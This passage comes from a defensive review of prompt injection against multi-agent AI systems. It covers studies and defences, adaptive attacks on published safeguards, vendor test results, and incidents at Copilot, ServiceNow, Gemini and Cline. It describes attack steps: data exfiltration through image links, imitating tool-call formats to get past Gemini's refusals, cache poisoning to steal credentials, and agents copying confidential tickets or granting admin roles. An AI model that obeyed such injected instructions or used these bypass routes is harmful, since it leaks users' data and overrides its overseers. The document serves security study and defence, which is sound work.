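- The agent retrieved a document that contained it in tiny white letters.
- A first agent, which had no terminal, read the poisoned document and asked a second agent to run the command.

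The original paper reported that 41.2% of 17 models ran the command for a user, 52.9% after retrieving it and 82.4% for another agent. A revised version, with 18 models and more prompts, gives 94.4%, 83.3% and 100%. The revision counts a model as vulnerable if any one of six prompts works in any of up to three runs. Under that rule most models end up vulnerable to everything, and the rates say little about how often an attack works. The detailed results allow a finer count:

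| Sender | Models that ran the command at least once | Combinations of model and prompt that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) |

The other agent was still the most effective sender, but its lead over the user was small. Nine models obeyed another agent on more prompts than they obeyed a document, five on fewer and four on the same number. The largest differences came from models that had resisted the documents well. Claude 4 Opus ran the command on one of six prompts when it came from a document and on five when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 went from none to five. This pattern is more worrying than the averages for a developer who chose a model because it ignores injected text.

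Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust between agents is the only explanation, because the agents had the same internal structure in every test. However, two other things changed. Commands from the user and the document came with suspicious text, such as demands to ignore everything the model knew, whereas the second agent received only the command. The second agent's system prompt also told it that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so running the command was the job its developers had described. To isolate trust, a test would have to send identical text to agents with identical instructions.

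A smaller experiment had the opposite result. Lupinacci and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool that could only run `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. The attacker added a semicolon and a malicious command after the address. This worked when the instruction came from the user or a document, because the agent passed the whole string to the tool. It failed when the instruction came through another agent, because the second agent picked out the address and discarded the rest. The second agent probably did this because it had a narrow job that needed only one value. But when the tool was `find`, a file-search program with an option for running other commands, the attack worked on all three models even through another agent.

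Results on newer models are less consistent. In Wang and Zhang's memory relay, the Claude models never passed the injected token on, but Claude Haiku apparently acted on another model's notes. *When Child Inherits* (2026), a study of how one injection spreads through a network of agents, points out that benchmarks such as AgentDojo evaluate agents singly and don't test which agent may give orders to which. Good scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show whether a model resists injections passed between agents.

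### Adding the sender's name

An agent may obey another agent's message because it mistakes the message for the user's. To prevent this, Lee and Tiwari had the harness put the sending agent's name in front of each message, a method they call LLM tagging. They tested tagging alone and with five established defences that also work through the prompt.

Tagging alone reduced attack success by only 5%. Lee and Tiwari don't find this surprising, since models also follow injections in text that the prompt clearly introduces as an email. Most of the other defences did little by themselves. Marking, which puts a symbol between words, stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari put underscores between the words of their injection, after which 76% of attacks succeeded.

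Some combinations did much better. Marking combined with tagging let no attacks through. Tagging let 3% through when combined with a warning never to change the user's instructions, and 16% when the user's request was repeated after each agent's message. The first result is odd, because tagging does almost nothing alone, yet it stopped the 76% of attacks that got past marking. The reason may be that the attack with underscores was written to beat marking alone, and Lee and Tiwari report no attack written to beat both defenses together. They used only handwritten attacks, and they warn that automatically generated ones may get past tagging.

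### Four defences in a six-agent system

In the ICML workshop paper *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested stronger defences on a system that analyses company filings. The system has an orchestrator and five specialist agents, which handle retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker controls outside content, such as a document or database record, but none of the agents.

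Paul and Nandy tested 14 attack methods with 50 texts each. Three methods use the user's input, four use tool outputs, and four use messages between agents. A message can, for example, imitate the format of a system message, or be so long that the receiver's own instructions no longer fit in its context. The last three methods manipulate the orchestrator into sending work to the wrong agent, combining results wrongly or failing to stop. The baseline system's system prompts told agents to reject unauthorised requests.

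They tested four defences:

- **Signing:** each message carries a signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Agents set unsigned messages aside.
- **Sanitising:** a check on every message that enters or leaves an agent examines its format and length and looks for instructions.
- **Scoped tools:** software outside the model limits each agent to the tools for its role.
- **Anomaly detection:** a separate agent watches the traffic for messages that don't fit the expected workflow.

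The attack success rates were:

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Overall, the reported attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Each defence mainly helps in one or two columns, which supports the paper's case for using several. But the results in the column on messages between agents, which bear most directly on checks at the handoff, are hard to explain.

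Sanitising made no difference there, although Paul and Nandy placed a sanitiser at every agent boundary. The sanitisers enforce a length limit, so they should have caught at least the overlong answers. Either they didn't run on these messages in the tests, which would leave scanning at the handoff untested, or they missed everything that the guardrails had missed, which would mean that scanning failed.

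Signing, by contrast, seems to have worked better than it should. Paul and Nandy say injected instructions can't forge a valid signature, but in their opening example, a compliance agent reads a poisoned tool output and sends the orchestrator a false approval. Like the venue summary, that approval would carry a valid signature. They also claim signing prevents three of the four methods in this group, but don't mention the fourth, overlong answers, which succeeded 28% of the time at baseline. If signing stopped the other three completely and had no effect on the fourth, the group's average would be 7%, so the reported 2.8% needs further explanation. Perhaps the tests inserted hostile messages from outside the agents, where the harness wouldn't have signed them. That would be a fair test of forged messages, but not of a genuine sub-agent that repeats what it read.

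The result for scoped tools is easier to accept. Paul and Nandy report that scoping stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, which follows from the design because the agent's model cannot override the restriction. Scoping does not stop attacks that misuse the tools an agent already has. The office assistant's orchestrator has both the contact list and the email tool for legitimate reasons, so its role would have to be split before scoping could stop the theft.

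Anomaly detection cut attacks on the orchestrator by 84%. A system for analysing filings follows much the same steps each time, which makes an unusual message easier to spot. An assistant that takes any request has no such routine, so the same detector might miss more attacks or raise more false alarms.

### Problems with the totals

The combined rate of 4.2% doesn't follow from the table. Paul and Nandy used the same number of texts for each method, so the overall rate should be the average over the 14 methods, which is 3.2% with all four defences. The error makes the defences look slightly less effective than the table shows.

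Several of the smaller figures also don't fit the described design. Fifty texts for each of four methods make 200 attempts, so the group's rate must be a multiple of 0.5%, which rules out 1.2%, 2.8% and 4.6%. The defended tests may have used a different number of runs than the paper gives, or some of the figures may be estimates. The broad differences, such as 43% against 9.5%, may well be real, but the decimals deserve little weight.

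Paul and Nandy ran every method on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest rate among the three. Each reported rate, including the baseline of 31.2%, is therefore a worst case, and a system built on any one of the models could have a lower rate. Their workshop slides label the baseline "no defenses", but the paper makes clear that it includes the guardrails.

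Paul and Nandy had also refined the attack texts to get past those guardrails and then kept them fixed, so the attacks were adapted to the baseline but not to the four defences. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt may do better.

### The missing comparison with a filter at the edge

The study is often relevant to the choice between one check and many, but it doesn't compare them. Even a perfect filter on the user's messages would have lowered the overall rate only from about 31% to 27%, because 11 of the 14 attack methods don't use that channel. This result reflects how Paul and Nandy chose their list of methods and doesn't measure how often real attackers use each one.

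A stronger alternative to checking at every boundary would be to filter all outside content, including tool outputs, and then trust messages between agents. In Paul and Nandy's threat model, the attacker controls only outside content, so any hostile message between agents must originate there. Suppose the 31% for messages between agents is the chance that an attack spreads once one agent has fallen for it, and that the two steps are independent. An attack that starts in a tool output would then complete both steps about 13% of the time (0.43 × 0.31). Sanitising tool outputs would reduce that to about 3% (0.095 × 0.31), without any check on messages between agents.

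That estimate depends on how the tests produced the compromised agent, which the paper does not explain. A direct test would run the same sanitiser in two versions of the system, one that checks only content from outside and one that also checks messages between agents. Comparing the results would show how much the extra checks help.

An experiment would also have to measure how much the defences slow the system and disrupt legitimate work. Paul and Nandy report that signing and sanitising add 225 milliseconds to a workflow that takes 4.8 seconds and involves 15 messages between agents, a delay few users would notice. But the sanitiser wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages. If its errors are independent and it checks each of the 15 messages once, about 30% of harmless workflows would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵). The paper doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the system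 still completed with the defences on.

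## Tests against attackers who adapt to the checks

Most of the experiments described so far used fixed attacks, but a real attacker whose email fails can reword it and send another. If enough rewording gets past any detector, putting one at every boundary adds delays and false alarms but makes the agent barely safer than putting one at the edge. Rewording would be a problem for both designs, since both depend on a detector to recognise an attack.

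### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the best support for the objection. The researchers, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Some of the 12 protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules.

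Each attack ran in a loop: produce candidate texts, try them on the defended model, and use the results to produce better ones. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways:

- An algorithm used the model's internal values to estimate which changes of wording would help (gradients).
- A language model wrote the candidates, and training rewarded it for those that worked (reinforcement learning).
- A language model rewrote the most successful candidates over many generations (search).
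- More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers used the attack method they thought most likely to succeed, set no tight limit on computing power, and checked the successes by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to separate data from instructions | Above 95% (search) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% (search) |
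| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradients) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% each (search) |
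| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design (search) |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a subset of scenarios where the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, the competition's human participants collectively succeeded every time.

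Many of the texts that got past the detectors presented the harmful step as a routine requirement of the task, much like the venue's rule about the contact list, and made no obvious attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues think detectors can't flag such texts without raising many more false alarms.

The search attack received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. The venue's owner would see neither, but could practise on their own copy if the office assistant used a detector that anyone can download. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether an attacker can break a defence at all, so their results give little indication of how much effort it takes. They also describe spotlighting as the use of special delimiters, a kind of marking that Hines and colleagues had advised against.

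The finding most relevant to checking at every boundary is that adding detectors does not solve the problem. The researchers report that their attacks got through even when they combined several guardrails. But three of the four detectors are small classifiers trained in much the same way, so they probably miss many of the same attacks. None of the 12 defences was a fixed rule on actions, such as a limit on outgoing email.

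### Newer tests

*AutoDojo* (2026) describes a less demanding attack, in which a language model improves an injection using a small number of queries. The paper tests this attack on ten defences. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Some defences still protected the agent, especially those that restrict the system around the model.

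Progent is a defence of this kind. Ordinary code enforces its policy, but a language model writes and updates the policy, so an attacker can try to manipulate that model. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers attacked the model, using a simulated user who approved the policy updates automatically. The attacks succeeded only about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Because the developers were testing their own system, a determined outsider might do better.

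Other developers have begun to test against attackers who adapt. The tests in *AttriGuard* (2026) give the attacker a description of the defence, a summary of what it blocked, and 200 tries per case. Low attack success rates in such tests can still be misleading. In *RAISED* (2026), an automated attacker earned no reward against most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from and never improved. The paper does not count this as robustness and leaves the question open. Automated tests also leave out human attackers, who did best in 2025. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) cites a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which human participants breached frontier models.

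### Repeated attempts in coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic publishes more than its competitors about how injection rates depend on the product and on the number of tries. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported rates for four kinds of use, OpenAI gave a single score for connectors against known attacks, and Google published no injection tests.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July 2026, gives rates with safeguards off and on. The figures below are for models using extended thinking, meaning they reason at length before acting. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

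| Use and model | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, off | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
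| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

The conditions differ from one use to the next:

- In coding, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan. It had practised on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models and got 200 attempts at each. The safeguard was the probe that scans tool results.
- In computer use, where the model operates a graphical screen, Shade practised directly on the 14 test cases and again got 200 attempts at each. The safeguard was again the probe.
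- In the browser, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, who got 10 attempts per scenario. The safeguard was auto mode, which combines the probe with the classifier that examines actions.

Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment, and every extra attempt risks detection.

A model that resists injection in one setting may not resist it in another. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 obeyed 0.45% of injections in coding, 0.82% in computer use and 29.7% in the browser. The attackers also differed, so the browser itself may not explain the whole gap.

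Safeguards helped less against a persistent attacker than against a single attempt. When Opus 4.8 worked on code without extended thinking, the probe cut the success rate per attempt by about three quarters, from 17.44% to 4.11%. But the number of scenarios an attacker could break within 200 attempts fell by only about a third, from 38 to 26.

A low average can also hide a weak scenario. In computer use, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of those successes came in one scenario, where the attacker's success rate was therefore roughly 7.5%. With the probe on, the attacker still broke one scenario, succeeding in about 7 of 200 attempts. The average would understate the risk for a developer whose product resembled that scenario.

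These numbers have fallen quickly with newer models. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

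Anthropic also tested other developers' models on a benchmark built with Gray Swan and the UK and US government AI institutes. It uses 1,130 attacks from human participants, selected because the attacks worked on several models. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran on public endpoints that may have had some. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the higher rates with 15 attempts show the effect of repeated tries rather than of attackers adapting.

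Two later releases continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performs as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions.

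The zero in the browser row led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic describes the evaluation as adaptive but doesn't say that the red-teamers refined their attacks against auto mode itself, which Nasr and colleagues showed can matter a great deal. There is also weak, second-hand evidence of a problem in coding, a different product with the same safeguards. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a digest of AI-written summaries, relays a post on Willison's blog about an attack that reportedly beat auto mode about 80% of the time.

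### NVIDIA's case for controls outside the model

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months in which the company's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them, assessed a range of agents. The most common protection the team found was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging inputs or outputs. The team routinely got past both by giving the agent a context in which a harmful request looked legitimate, moving towards the request in small steps, or hiding the harm inside ordinary work.

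Judging models had particular trouble with software development. Developers routinely install packages and run tests, so a judge tends to approve those commands. When an attacker controls the package, the same commands can run the attacker's code.

The team found four recurring weaknesses: anyone on the internal network could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, the agent could connect to any outside address, and it could read access keys and passwords in plain text. NVIDIA recommends fixing these with controls the model cannot change. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Where the network blocked outgoing connections, the team had to work entirely through the agent, which slowed the attack and made it less reliable.

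The block did not always stop the theft. In some cases the agent gave the team its credentials in the chat window, which the network rule did not cover, so NVIDIA advises keeping long-lived secrets where the agent cannot reach them.

This is a field report, not a controlled comparison, and NVIDIA makes one of the sandboxes the report recommends. Most of the agents were connected to a chat where the team could read each reply and adjust its attack, which is easier than attacking only by planting text on a web page.

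Security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, take a similar position in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They write that "the model is never the control" and want software to refuse every tool call that no policy permits. They also want an agent to retrieve only what its user may see, but that limit would not have stopped the venue attack, because the user was allowed to see the contact list.

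### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A developer who expects some injections to succeed can limit the harm they cause. Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Under Meta's Rule of Two, as Fogel put it in the talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine, an agent should have no more than two of the three in any session that doesn't require human approval.

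The office assistant's orchestrator can read the contact list, receives text from strangers and sends email, so it has all three. Its developers could remove any one of them:

- They could stop it from loading private data once it has read outside text.
- They could reduce outside text to fixed fields such as price and capacity.
- They could let it draft emails that only the user can send.

After a successful injection, the attacker would then lack either data to steal, a way to instruct the agent, or a way to send data out. Each option also removes something useful, and the third relies on the user to read the draft.

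An agent that never reads outside text directly can still be exposed to it through a sub-agent's summary, so developers have to count that exposure too.

Fogel says both ideas help limit damage but are not complete defences, and that research has shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' invitations and can edit a private calendar might delete its user's appointments without sending anything.

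### What checks at boundaries still offer

Supporters of boundary checks can accept that a determined attacker will eventually beat a detector. They can still argue that the checks stop ordinary attacks, show where an attack entered, and make the attacker do more work if the checks fail independently of one another.

There is good evidence that checks stop ordinary attacks. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attempts, and Anthropic's tables show lower attack success rates per attempt in almost every comparison. How much a check helps depends heavily on its quality. In earlier browser tests by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of the attacks the model encountered. Improved safeguards reduced this to 1.4%, but the original ones reduced it only to 7.6%, so a developer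 could install checks like the original ones at every boundary and gain very little.

Much less evidence supports the claim about tracing attacks. Wang and Zhang could follow an injection from stage to stage because they had planted a token in it, which a real attacker won't do. A detector that misses an attack also raises no alarm to show where the text came in. Failed attempts may raise alarms before one succeeds, but Anthropic's tables do not show how often that happens. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend keeping complete logs of prompts, tool calls and responses. These would help investigators more reliably, and developers can keep them without running any detector.

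There is only partial evidence on how much effort the checks add for attackers. In coding, the probe reduced successful attempts on Opus 5 from about one in 180 to one in 560, so an attacker would need roughly three times as many tries on average. *AutoDojo*'s low-effort attacker beat PIGuard 28% of the time, and the stronger search by Nasr and colleagues beat it 71% of the time. This fits the idea that more effort helps the attacker, though the two tests used different set-ups. If an attacker can copy a defence and practise on it, extra tries may take only computing time.

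Few tests have examined whether different checks fail independently, which determines how much protection a second check adds. Anthropic says that its probe and action classifier fail independently because the probe examines what comes in and the classifier examines what goes out. The browser results are encouraging, with auto mode cutting successful attempts on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, a factor of nearly 400. In the coding tests, the probe alone reduced them by a factor of three or four. If it did about as well in the browser, the classifier must have stopped around 99% of the remaining attacks, and most of the protection came from checking actions. This is only an inference, because the browser table gives results only for no safeguards and for both together. Testing each safeguard alone, against attackers who had practised on the pair, would show how often both miss the same attack.

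## Incidents in deployed products

In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found ways to pass instructions to AI agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot, ServiceNow, Google Gemini and the release process of Cline, a coding tool. Security researchers demonstrated the attacks on Copilot, ServiceNow and Gemini and reported no real victims. At Cline, an unknown person used a compromised credential to publish an unauthorised release. All four companies had some protection in place.

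### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. Only employees can question it, but anyone can send an employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, showed that one email was enough to steal data. The attack, which Microsoft registered as CVE-2025-32711, went like this:

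1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant text and retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains the most sensitive information in the context.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends that information to the attacker's server.

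The employee doesn't have to click on anything. To make retrieval more likely, Ravia's team at the security company Aim wrote one long email with sections on common topics, such as staff onboarding and leave.

The attack crossed from an outside email into the model's context, from the model into the browser, and from the browser to the outside network. Microsoft had a check at each of these boundaries:

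- A classifier looked for injections before text reached the model. The email's instructions appeared to be for its human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the classifier passed them.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual notation for them but missed an alternative notation that works equally well.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

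EchoLeak therefore got past checks at several boundaries, not just one at the edge. Gruss of Aim told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points, and that it failed because AI is unpredictable and the attack surface is large. This explains the classifier's failure better than those of the link filter and the browser rule, which were ordinary code with exact answers. A programmer can close a gap in either of those once someone finds it, but attackers can always try another wording on the classifier.

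Aim reported the EchoLeak attack in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the public disclosure. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips the alternative link notation and embedded images from incoming external content. The paper calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The attack worked on a deployed product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

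Ravia proposes the more general rule that text from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to internal data. This is close to the labelling systems described earlier. Reddy and Gujral also recommend enclosing outside text in tags, which would probably have helped less, since plain delimiters did poorly in tests.

### A support ticket in ServiceNow

Now Assist is ServiceNow's set of AI agents for handling records such as support tickets. Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, showed that a user with few permissions could use it to read a confidential ticket. The attack used the description field of a new ticket, which the user could fill in freely.

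When an administrator had an agent process this ticket, the agent read an instruction in the description to first copy the confidential ticket's contents into it. The agent could only read and summarise tickets, but Now Assist agents can find and recruit each other, so the orchestrator gave the job to one that could edit records. That agent copied the confidential text into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out.

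The instruction passed from the ticket to a fairly harmless agent, then to a more powerful one, which changed the database. Two protections failed to stop it. ServiceNow's access rules prevented the user from opening the confidential ticket directly, but the agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was also on during the attack, and Costello does not explain why it missed the instruction. The miss would be a gap in coverage if the protection skipped the description field, but not if it scanned the field and let the instruction through.

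Costello calls this second-order prompt injection, and it closely resembles the second-order SQL injection that got past PHP's magic quotes.

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated the product's documentation. Costello agreed that the behaviour came from the settings, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI", and he found it alarming because it wasn't a bug. By default, agents deployed to the same channel join one team and can discover each other, often without the customer's knowledge.

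Customers therefore have to fix the problem themselves. Costello advises them to require a person's approval for tools that edit records or send email, and to put agents with different duties in separate teams. He also recommends AppOmni's own monitoring product.

### Logs and search history in Google Gemini

Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes two ways to inject instructions into Gemini and one way to extract data from it. Both injection methods used records that a user would normally regard as their own.

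**Server logs.** A browser identifies itself to each website with a short line of text, which the sender can replace with anything. Google Cloud copies this line into the website's logs. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, sent a test server a request with instructions in place of the line. As in SQL injection, the text ended its field early so that Gemini Cloud Assist would not read the rest as part of the log entry. When the researchers acted as the server's owner and asked Gemini to explain the entry, its summary included their phishing link. An attacker would need no account, only a publicly accessible server to target.

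**Search history.** Gemini can tailor its answers to a user's past Google searches. Tenable built a website that made a visitor's browser submit searches the visitor had not typed. Google saved these in the visitor's history, and Gemini later treated them as the visitor's own. Very long searches did not work, so Tenable split its instructions to Gemini across several shorter ones.

An injected instruction could make Gemini use its browsing tool to open a page on the attacker's server and include the user's saved information or location in the URL.

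This attack crossed three boundaries: from an outsider's request or website into stored records, from those records into Gemini's context, and from Gemini to an outside server. Google had already protected the answers Gemini displayed by blocking outside images, routing links through a Google address, and cutting off some suspicious output. These protections did not apply when the browsing tool fetched a page, because fetching a page displays nothing in the answer. Gemini sometimes refused prompts that looked like injections, including Tenable's first attempt to send data through the browsing tool. The researchers got past this by imitating the format of Gemini's internal tool calls, which they had found in its "Show thinking" display.

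Google fixed all three problems. It stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries, withdrew the vulnerable version of the search model, and blocked the browsing tool from sending data out during an indirect injection. The changes to log summaries and browsing limit the damage from an injection but do not prevent one. A false log entry might still cause Gemini to give an engineer a summary that wrongly shows no problems.

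### An issue title in Cline's release process

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a Claude-based agent to their project on GitHub, a site for hosting code. It started automatically whenever someone opened an issue, such as a bug report. As the security researcher Adnan Khan explained under the name adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, the workflow copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands, which give broad control over the computer. Khan described how an attacker could use this to publish a release of Cline:

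1. The title tells the agent to install a package containing the attacker's code. When Khan tried this on a copy of the project, Claude installed the package every time.
2. The code fills the project's cache, a store of reusable files, until GitHub deletes the legitimate contents. It then puts tampered files in their place.
3. Overnight, the workflow that publishes test versions loads these files. The attacker's code now runs with access to the publishing credentials.
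4. The attacker uses the credentials to publish a new version.

Cline's developers had limited the agent's GitHub access so that it could reply to issues but not change the code. They also required a maintainer's approval for production releases. Neither measure protected the cache, which every workflow in the project could write to, and the credentials for test versions also worked for production versions. Neither Khan nor Cline mentions any scan of the issue title.

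Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply, and published it on 9 February. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. But when the developers replaced their credentials, they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool. On 17 February, someone used the still-active token to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. This version stayed up for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code in it and no theft of user data.

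Someone clearly misused the token, but the evidence that they got it through prompt injection is circumstantial. Khan found signs of cache tampering in runs between 31 January and 3 February, and regards the issue agent as the most obvious entry point, though not a confirmed one. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* page says an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker's aim is also unclear.

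Rizwan writes that Cline's original arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access." Cline has since stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that links each release to a particular workflow run. It will give any future agents of this kind read-only access and no shell.

### Other reports from 2026

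Other coding agents had much the same weakness. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* covers a demonstration that Aonan Guan published in April 2026, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. According to Guan's account, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), all three agents read text from GitHub, add it to their task, and run tools based on the result. An outsider's issue or proposed code change could therefore make an agent reveal the project's access keys.

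According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the attacker needs no server because the stolen keys also leave through GitHub. Blocking connections to unknown addresses would probably not have stopped the theft, since an agent that works on GitHub must be able to write there.

Two reports describe attempts in the wild:

- The security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. This establishes that someone tried the attack, whether or not any agent paid.
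- TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* covers an attack that the company Forever Security says it found on a customer's computer. Someone had placed a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read for standing instructions, in the Downloads folder. It directed agents to install malware and send out login tokens. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

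Forever Security could not determine how the file got there, but suspects that a website made the browser download it. Its researchers reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. They think the vendors have nothing to patch, because coding agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md files. In the ServiceNow case, the vendor itself called the behaviour intended.

Case reports like these prove that a path existed and that the checks on it missed at least one attack. They are poor evidence of how common such paths are, because researchers publish the attacks that work, and many of these researchers sell protection. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July, but a failure rate can't be calculated from successful attacks alone.

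Successful checks mostly go unreported. Reddy and Gujral say Copilot's classifier would have flagged a crude injection, and Tenable saw Gemini refuse some prompts, so both companies' checks stopped some attacks. Without a count of those attacks, nobody can calculate how often the checks fail.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Ox found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills it flagged as suspicious. Because these percentages cover only flagged components, the rates among all servers and skills could be far lower.

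### Which cases needed a limit on actions

Scanning for injections would have helped in only some of these cases, but limiting what the agent could do or display would have stopped the main harm in each. These are judgements from the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the attacks with the extra checks in place.

| Case | Another scan for injections | A limit that would have stopped the main harm |
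|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Unlikely to help, because the email had already passed one | No outside images or links in answers |
| ServiceNow | Unclear, because protection was already on | Approval before an agent edits a record |
| Gemini, server logs | Could well have caught it | No clickable links in log summaries |
| Gemini, search history | Might have caught it if it covered several searches together | No user data in links or page requests |
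| Cline | Could have caught crude attempts | No shell commands for the agent |

The server log is the best case for another scan. A line that should contain the name of a browser should not contain instructions to an assistant, so even a simple scanner might catch them with few false alarms. The split searches are a reason to scan where the harness assembles the context, because a scanner that checked each search separately could have passed every fragment.

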